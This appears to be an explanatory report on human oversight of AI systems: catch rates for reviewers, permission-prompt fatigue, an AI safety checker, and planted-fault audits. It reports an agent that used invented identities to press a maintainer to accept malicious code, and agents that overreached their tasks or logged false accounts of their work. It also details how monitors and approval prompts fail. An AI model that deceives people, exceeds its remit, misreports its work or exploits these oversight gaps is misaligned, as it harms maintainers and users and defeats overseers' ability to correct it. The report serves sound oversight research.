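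Fifteen engineers is a small sample, and people who are talking aloud to a researcher don't work as they normally would. The engineers' failure to ask for security is still informative because they knew about the dangers, so more training about them might not have helped. Bappy and colleagues argue that engineers used to think about security while writing code and now leave it until they review what the AI has written, when they are short of time. Longer experience didn't reliably lead to better results.

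*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared real code changes by agents and people on GitHub and found no class of security flaw that was more common overall in the agents' changes. Agents left passwords and keys in the code less often than people did, in 0.9% of changes compared with 2.2%, though one of the five agents did so more often than people. Reviewers may therefore face far more changes than before, with about as many flaws in each.

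### What automated tests add and miss

Automated tests run on every change without taking reviewers' time or being affected by fatigue, so they suit a company whose code output has tripled. A fault gets through if no test uses an input that triggers it, or if a test's expected result is wrong.

Existing tests miss many bugs. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), programmers' existing tests caught 5 of 29 known bugs in real Python projects. Tests written by an AI model caught 20, but the model had seen a description of each bug and the code that fixed it. Such tests can help ensure that old bugs don't return, but the comparison doesn't show that AI would find unknown bugs.

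*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave test writers inputs known to trigger the faults, along with a written description of what each program should do. Even with this help, their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written Python functions. The test writers already had the right inputs, so the remaining difficulty was stating the correct result.

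Sometimes the correct result depends on a rule that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted several faults of this type. In one, aircraft software called for maintenance only after a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and number of flights, when reaching either limit should have been enough. The code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that rule.

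The agency could easily make the same kind of mistake. A programmer or an AI tool might write the condition for the disability supplement as "sixteen hours or fewer" instead of "fewer than sixteen". If the same tool then writes the tests from that code, they will treat someone who works exactly sixteen hours as eligible, and they will pass. The engineer who reviews the code may not know the rule, and the benefits official who does know it doesn't read code.

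Security scanners, which search code for known patterns of weakness, have similar gaps. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers checked 1,080 pieces of AI-written code by hand and judged 39% of them vulnerable. The scanner CodeQL flagged only 20%, so it caught at most about half of the vulnerable samples. Another scanner, Semgrep, flagged 40%, close to the human figure, but it may have flagged many secure samples and missed vulnerable ones. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL flagged none of 90 samples whose flaws the researchers had proved mathematically.

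Tests can also make human reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

### A maintainer who said no

People sometimes catch serious problems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project. The agent used invented identities to press for approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

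AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It credits human review and good security practice, but adds that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. AISI first learned that something was wrong when its security team noticed unusual network traffic three days after the behaviour began.

The incident shows that a human reviewer can stop a determined and deceptive agent. A single case can't establish a catch rate, and a maintainer who had been fooled might not have known there was anything to report. The maintainer also had a reason for suspicion, since strangers were pushing for approval of a code change. An engineer at the benefits agency who reviews a change from the agency's own coding agent has no such cue, and is usually looking for a mistake rather than an attack.

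### Catch rates by task

| Task | Who or what did the checking | Share caught | What counted as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 doctors | About 33% | The doctor's edits removed the error |
| Diagnosing written cases with wrong advice available | 22 doctors | About 62% (rough estimate) | The doctor put the right diagnosis first |
| Rating mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | The radiologist chose the right category |
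| Testing real projects with known bugs | AI-written tests, given each bug's description and fix | 69% | A test failed |
| Testing real projects with known bugs | Existing human-written tests | 17% | A test failed |
| Testing AI-written functions | Improved tests | At most about 30% | A test failed |
| Scanning AI-written code for security flaws | CodeQL | At most about 51% in one set, none in another | The scanner flagged the sample |

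Averaging these figures, even just the ones for people, would be misleading. A radiologist who ignored the suggestion entirely would still have rated about one mammogram in five wrongly, so radiologists could not have reached 100%, whereas a doctor could in principle have fixed every faulty reply. The researchers also chose how obvious the planted faults were and how often they appeared, from 22% of the drafted replies to half of the written cases. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so a catch rate is incomplete without the rate of false alarms.

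Pooling the raw counts would be no better. The 20 doctors had 80 chances to fix a faulty reply and fixed about 27, while the existing human-written tests caught 5 of 29 known bugs. The pooled rate is about 32 out of 109, or 29%, which is closer to the doctors' rate than to the tests' only because each doctor had four faults to find.

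## How well do people supervise an agent while it works?

Someone who supervises an agent has to judge unfinished work from what the software shows them, and the agent usually works faster than they can read. A doctor editing an AI-drafted reply, by contrast, can read all of it before sending it.

### What the supervisor sees

Suppose an official at the benefits agency supervises the agent that merges duplicate records. Before the run, the official may see a plan such as "match on name, date of birth and address, then archive the older record". During the run, the screen fills with the agent's tool calls (searches, commands and edits), often with a sentence explaining each one. A permission prompt sometimes halts the agent until the official answers. At the end, the agent writes a summary. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for agents that use a web browser, also shows the browser live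 and keeps screenshots.

Permission prompts require an answer but tend to show very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. If a prompt read "merge_records 48213 77120", the official couldn't tell from it whose records those were.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases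 where something went wrong, so they don't show how often prompts work.

Some problems never trigger a permission prompt. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that stayed inside the workspace opened to them but did more than they were asked to do.

### One dangerous command per session

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

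The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its AI checker, which blocks actions it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Anthropic adds that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

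| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the checker had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), little more than half a percentage point above the checker alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed (5%), but would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the checker's. People were therefore a poor backup for the checker in this test, because they tended to miss the same commands.

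Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, since the checker's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the drop may come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue.

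The 13.6% may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers were in a disposable environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they might have noticed a dangerous command and approved it anyway. Developers would probably take more care with their own company's database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results in the article announcing that the checker would replace permission prompts by default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, is convinced that the fatigue is real and prefers the checker to constant prompts. He notes, however, that the checker would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

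The biggest gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a different test, so it clearly doesn't block everything. But without figures for the same sessions, readers can't tell how much extra interruption came with the 89%, or how often the testers refused harmless commands.

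Using a "clearly dangerous" command also matters, because it tests whether people notice danger they can recognise from a single line. People may do better relative to the checker when they have information it lacks. For example, an official who knows that two claimants are twins would refuse to merge their records, even though the surname, address and date of birth match.

Even allowing for these objections, the testers caught too few dangerous commands for the permission prompt to be a good safeguard. If developers caught four times as many on their own systems, they would still approve nearly half of them. Anthropic distinguishes clicking through prompts from careful review. Its earlier article says that using the checker in place of someone who really does check every action is "arguably a regression", and the August article advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems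 themselves.

### A study where people did better

People caught far more in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

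The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and wrongly refused 5.9% of the actions the assistant needed to take. Anthropic's test has no comparable figure for wrong refusals.

Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of these were for actions they should have refused, so they had good reason to keep reading them. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The experiment can't separate these effects, and the participants had nothing real at stake.

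The results also depended heavily on the action. Of these 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some who allowed the phone call may have thought it was a good idea, in which case allowing it was hardly a failure of attention, even though the call was overreach by Yan's definition.

In a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the required actions automatically and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts didn't visibly help. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

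A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see those prompts.

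### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Users who click without looking could produce this rate, but so could careful users if nearly all the prompts were for harmless actions. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the catch rate and f the share of harmless requests that people reject, then

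rejection rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and users reject 300 in total. The approval rate is 97% whether those 300 include all 10 harmful requests or none of them, so it doesn't show how well users catch harmful requests.

An approval rate is more useful for judging how well people catch harmful requests when those requests are common. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests were harmful and people rejected 300, they caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. An organisation that can't reasonably estimate how many requests are harmful has to plant some to measure the catch rate, as Anthropic did.

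A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article reported a rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users reject has more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

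The 97% also excludes actions that no longer prompt the user for permission. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off entirely.

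Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study from early 2026, reports that the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among people who have used Claude Code at least 750 times. The interruption rate also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. But someone who has switched off approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop anything, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention.

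### Why people reject plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, which describe the whole task in ordinary language.

The 39% isn't a catch rate either, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. It does show that people who rarely refuse a command will still object when they can understand what they're shown and care about the choice.

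Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar preference for plans when they interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They identified four kinds of oversight work, which were setting limits before giving the agent a task, working out a plan with it, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing the result. The developers put considerable effort into planning. Some wrote part of the code to show the agent what they wanted, and many split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.

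The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. Some noticed trouble only indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Correcting the agent partway through often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

When reviewing the result, several developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between". This saves a lot of time, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan. At the benefits agency, an official might approve a plan to match records on name, date of birth and address. If the agent then finds that many addresses are blank and treats two blanks as a match, some of the merged records will belong to different people, but the plan will still look sensible.

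Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers generally gave their agents small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is why they saw little need to watch. The typical task may still be short, since Claude Code worked for a median of 45 seconds before handing back to the user, according to jc-aiwiki. A developer can reasonably ignore the screen for 45 seconds and then read the result, but doing the same during a two-hour run is much riskier.

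People who plan or review carefully may not be careful about permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission decisions separately, so little is known about whether the same developers do both well.

### Checking without finding the fault

An attentive supervisor can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the agent's code that the supplied tests didn't detect. They told participants that those tests covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

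Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the failures. But in 23 cases that checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work.

In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Ordinary charges showed nothing wrong, but a participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the hidden fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

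Participants were usually confident in the code even when the fault remained, so their confidence gave little warning. In 34 of the 43 such cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

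Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with agents that browse the web. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

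In a second study, 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished runs using different displays. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the displays may not account for the whole gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can choose a good method and still get a wrong answer by carrying out one step badly, and a flowchart shows the method more clearly than it shows that kind of error.

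Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and tested the result on 12 new people. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. If an agency asked its officials whether they liked the new screen, it might therefore get encouraging answers even though the officials missed nearly as many faults as before.

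Watching the agent live can still help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with a consent box already ticked. Agents often failed to recognise these tricks, or put finishing the task ahead of avoiding them. An agent and a person who watched it and could take over avoided more of them together. But supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and some tricks still worked.

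### Interrupting midway or judging at the end

If people can't watch everything an agent does, it could stop at a few chosen points and ask them to check its work so far. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared this with checking only at the end. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping basket, edited an image or played a cooking game. When participants found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

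The researchers chose the stopping points with a model that uses an estimate of how often each step succeeds to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding mistakes and redoing work. In the image task, each of the 12 steps had a 91% chance of being right, so the chance of a run with no mistakes was about 32% (0.91^12). A person checking only at the end would usually find a mistake and have to redo part of the work.

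Checking midway cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. Most of the saving came from tasks with a mistake near the start, which took about 29% less time. Checking midway made little difference when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% to the time when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had only the most recent steps to consider.

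Developers seem to want something similar. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

But Zhou and colleagues measured time, so their results don't show that people catch more mistakes midway than at the end. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. More reliable agents would also make stopping to check less worthwhile. If each step were right 99% of the time, about 89% of 12-step runs would contain no mistake, and most checks would find nothing.

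Seeing an agent fail may not keep people alert for long, and one correct task afterwards could bring back the habit of approving without looking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second situation.

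Time is also an incomplete measure when the agent takes a step it can't undo, such as posting a letter to the wrong address. A check before that step can prevent the harm, even if it slows the whole task.

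## What makes reviewers more effective?

Most proposed remedies for weak review have little evidence behind them. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that research on human oversight consists mainly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. In those studies, a few remedies have helped and several have made no clear difference. Others, such as rotation and enforced breaks, have only been proposed.

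### Judging first

An official who reads a draft before thinking about the case tends to start from the draft's answer. The benefits agency could first show the official only the cleaner's letter and her file, and ask, "Can she apply for the supplement?" Once the official has looked up her twelve hours and the sixteen-hour rule and answered yes, the draft's sentence "there would be no point in applying" contradicts the official's own answer. This suits a claim with a short answer, but nobody can do this for every sentence in a letter.

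*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people who had to reason about a problem before seeing an AI recommendation relied less on wrong advice, though this was often less convenient. The study then tested a related idea for text. Its 398 participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries, then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages were flawed. For the essay, some participants had an ordinary chatbot, while others had one that discussed their ideas but didn't offer to write text until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument.

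Both groups found 49% of the flaws, so thinking first did not help people find more of them. It did make checking faster, at an average of 17.4 minutes instead of 22.2. When people who thought first found a flaw, they were also better at saying whether the passage misreported the evidence or reasoned badly from it (90% correct, compared with 78%). But they had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so they saved no time overall.

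Preparing might still be worthwhile for someone who checks many texts about the same material. But each of the agency's letters concerns a different person, so an official would have to prepare again for every letter. If that adds a minute to each of the 500 letters a day that mention eligibility, the agency needs a little over one extra reviewer.

### Delays and required answers

Delaying AI help doesn't ensure that people think first. In a third group in the same experiment, the chatbot's writing function became available after a set time, whatever the participant had written. Of the 60 people who received it before they finished, 38 had not yet stated a position with a supporting argument, and 16 had an empty page. This group found 53% of the flaws, which is not significantly different from 49%.

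Requiring reviewers to answer a question at least makes them do something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts written from those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

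The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but its lead was significant only over the "what if" group, not over the group that answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no questions. The researchers still favour the assumptions questions, but the two analyses conflict, so an agency has no good reason to adopt the questions yet. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't measurably improve their accuracy, so asking reviewers what helps them is a poor way to choose a remedy.

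If an agency asks officials for written reasons only when they stop a letter, it can discourage them from stopping doubtful ones. If it asks for a reason for every letter, officials will probably start pasting in the same sentence.

### Explanations and confidence marks

An explanation should help a reviewer judge whether an answer is sound, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that simple explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is hard and people have something to gain from getting it right.

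These results may be compatible, because some simple explanations are easy to check and others only sound reasonable. For example, the official can look up both numbers in "She works 12 hours and the limit is 16", but "She is in work, so she is unlikely to qualify" makes the false sentence in the cleaner's letter more persuasive.

The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, which could direct a reviewer to the doubtful parts of a text. It gives no evidence that they help reviewers catch more errors in generated text, and it warns that systems often can't detect the limits of their own abilities. If the agency's system has an old copy of the sixteen-hour rule, it may mark a false statement as certain, and the official will spend her two minutes checking other statements.

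### Evidence the agent didn't write

A reviewer who reads only an agent's account of its work will miss any errors in that account. In one session run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a takeaway order. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two items. Checking the basket would have exposed the error in seconds.

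Reviewers find it harder to notice what an agent never looked at. When participants asked the agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, most wrong answers came from runs in which it didn't scroll down to the appetiser section, even though the section's heading was visible. Neither the log nor the finished list showed the missing recipes.

Showing reviewers all the raw material doesn't solve the problem either, because nine of the 12 participants complained that the existing record was too long, repetitive or hard to follow. The redesigned display helped people find errors faster but left their accuracy almost unchanged. None of these studies compared reviewers who had only the agent's summary with reviewers who had only the underlying evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected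 how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

### Workload, rotation and training

Giving reviewers more time has better support than most remedies, though the evidence is indirect. Patent examiners with fewer hours per application grant weaker patents, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions. Limiting each reviewer to five hours of reading a day instead of seven raises the number of reviewers the agency needs for the 500 letters from 12 to 17.

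Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI, but they don't test any of these. The EDPS also discusses rotation, but to stop auditors and review panels from growing too close to the organisation they check. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, an official who knows that the software is timing her can leave a letter open without reading it.

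The EDPS recommends training reviewers with real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. General instruction may not be enough, since flawed advice still misled doctors in the Pakistani trial who had received 20 hours of training on AI.

### Who gains from an approval

Reviewers who benefit when work is released have a reason to check it less carefully. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

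Mitchell and colleagues would therefore separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and remove targets that reward volume. The agency could have its reviewers report to the head of appeals instead of the manager who has to clear the post. The experiments show why this might help but didn't test it. Separation may leave reviewers further from the engineers who can fix the system, and the EDPS warns that formal safeguards can fail when the organisation's norms are biased.

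The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine the reviewers as well as the software, including how often they follow it. Police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor would want to investigate that rate, even though the system may often have been right. The agency could also collect complaints and appeals from the people affected, but the cleaner won't complain because she doesn't know that her letter is wrong. The agency would therefore have to telephone some recipients and ask what they understood.

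### Planting faults

Deliberately planting faults in the work under review can show whether any of these remedies works in a particular office, and may also keep reviewers alert. In the United States, airport security staff regularly see fake weapons inserted into their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real ones. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests for AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested companies' AI monitors this way, but they know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

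*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for planting a fault, developed for scientific work. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces one known change. At the agency, two officials could check a letter against the file and the rules, save it, and change "you can apply" to "there would be no point in applying". To plant an omission, they could delete the sentence about the sixteen-hour limit. Reviewers should have to mark the fault or say what is missing, so that stopping a letter because of its greeting doesn't count as catching the fault.

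The planted faults should resemble the ones the system makes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record defects in AI-generated work, along with what kind of human review the work had received, how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover. Such a record is a good source of faults to plant. It contains only faults that somebody noticed, though, so the agency should add some that it fears but hasn't seen.

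The agency should plant faults at random across reviewers, times of day and kinds of enquiry. Planting five a day among the 500 letters would give it 50 results in ten working days and raise the share of faulty letters by only about one percentage point. If every fourth letter were wrong, reviewers would be on their guard.

A planted fault must never reach a claimant. The safest method is to address the letter to a fictitious person, with a matching test file for the reviewer to look up. The software gives the letter a hidden mark and blocks it from being posted, whatever the reviewer decides. Before the post leaves, someone outside the review team compares the blocked letters with the list of planted ones. If the list has five letters and the software blocked only four, nothing leaves until they find the fifth. Engineers can plant faults in a separate copy of the code that nobody can merge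 into the live software. For a permission prompt, changing the text on the screen is enough.

### What 30 out of 50 means

If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults, the catch rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Another 50 faults would probably give a slightly different figure, so the agency needs a range as well. With p for the catch rate and n for the number of planted faults, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

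The estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus 13.6 percentage points, or about 46% to 74%. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which is better suited to small samples, gives roughly 45% to 73%. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true catch rate. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many faults.

Fifty faults are too few to rank individuals. Twelve reviewers would see about four each, and if all of them had a true catch rate of 60%, one or two would find all four by luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two working methods with catch rates of 60% and 70%, the agency would need about 350 planted faults under each, which would take 70 working days per method at five faults a day.

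The catch rate also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose the 50 faults were 25 false statements, of which reviewers found 20, and 25 omissions, of which they found 10. If four in five real faults are omissions, the expected catch rate in practice is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. The agency should also count false alarms.

An organisation can use the same 50 faults to test whether a second reader is worth the money. The EDPS recommends this "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, with one person checking the other's verdict or both judging separately. If two officials each find 30 faults and their misses are unrelated, together they should find about 42. If 25 of the faults they find are the same, together they find only 35, for twice the staff time.

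Planting faults only in the letters that people read doesn't measure how many faulty letters never reach them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting faults across all the work and counting how many get past both the software and the people. If the agency's software picks out 70 of 100 faulty letters for review and officials catch 60% of those, they stop 42, and the other 58 would go out.

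### When reviewers know

People who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how many real faults reviewers catch. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted letters, for example because the fictitious claimants all have new case numbers. Some may stop anything doubtful to protect their score. Others may assume that a real fault was planted and not report its cause.

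*Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing neutral conditions with an announced audit. The agency could tell one randomly chosen group of reviewers that the day's letters contain planted faults, tell another group nothing that day, and compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarms. All reviewers should know that the agency sometimes plants faults, because discovering secret tests could destroy their trust.

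The extra alertness that planted faults produce isn't necessarily a flaw in the method. The airport system inserts false weapons at unpredictable moments and shows the screener at once whether they caught one, partly to keep them attentive. If the agency plants faults all year, the measured rate includes this effect and reflects the service claimants get. After planting them only for a fortnight in March, the agency may well find that reviewers catch fewer faults in April. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to game the test than a mark on their record would.

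### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

All of these remedies depend on the reviewer knowing the work well enough to recognise a fault. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that overseeing AI erodes this knowledge, because people who rely on automation get less practice at finding evidence, weighing it and doing the task themselves. In their account, reviewers step in less often as the system improves, and mostly in the rare, difficult cases where they need those skills most.

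The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator can't follow every step in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, so Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Designers also leave operators the tasks that couldn't be automated, which tend to be the hardest.

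At the benefits agency, today's reviewers may know the sixteen-hour rule because they spent years writing these letters. Someone hired next year may never write one, and so may never develop that skill. The agency would then have the same problem as if its current reviewers had lost theirs.

Mitchell and colleagues add that bad oversight could make the system worse. If developers train it on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the system may learn to produce more output of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

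The evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Su and colleagues cite education research in which unrestricted access to a chatbot improved students' performance while they had it but worsened their performance on their own afterwards. They also cite experiments in which people wrote better without AI after it had shown them useful examples. In their own experiment, people who had just used the ordinary chatbot found 49% of the flaws, compared with about 45% for people who had written without AI. This result shows no sign of immediate harm, but a single session is too short to erode a skill.

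Real accidents are hard to interpret too. The EDPS attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 partly to pilots who relied on automation and didn't understand it well enough to fly the aircraft when it failed. Poor training could explain that just as well as lost skill.

A direct test would be to plant faults in the work that the same reviewers check for a year or more and see whether their catch rate fell. Boredom could also lower the rate, so the reviewers would need to write some letters without AI to show whether they still knew the rules. Mitchell and colleagues report no such study of people who oversee agents, and they call for more research on the effect.

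Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will make these skills less necessary, but argue that a reviewer needs the same skills to judge an explanation, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The redesigned display supports their argument, since it saved time without clearly improving accuracy. AI checkers are a more serious challenge to their view. Anthropic's checker stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, so for dangers that a checker can recognise, keeping people in practice may not be worth the effort.

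Somebody still has to decide what the checker should look for and whether its results are right. A checker can compare twelve hours with sixteen, but it takes someone who knows the benefit to notice that the rule has changed, or that a claimant's hours vary from week to week and the file shows only the last week. The agency may therefore need fewer skilled people, but it will still need some.

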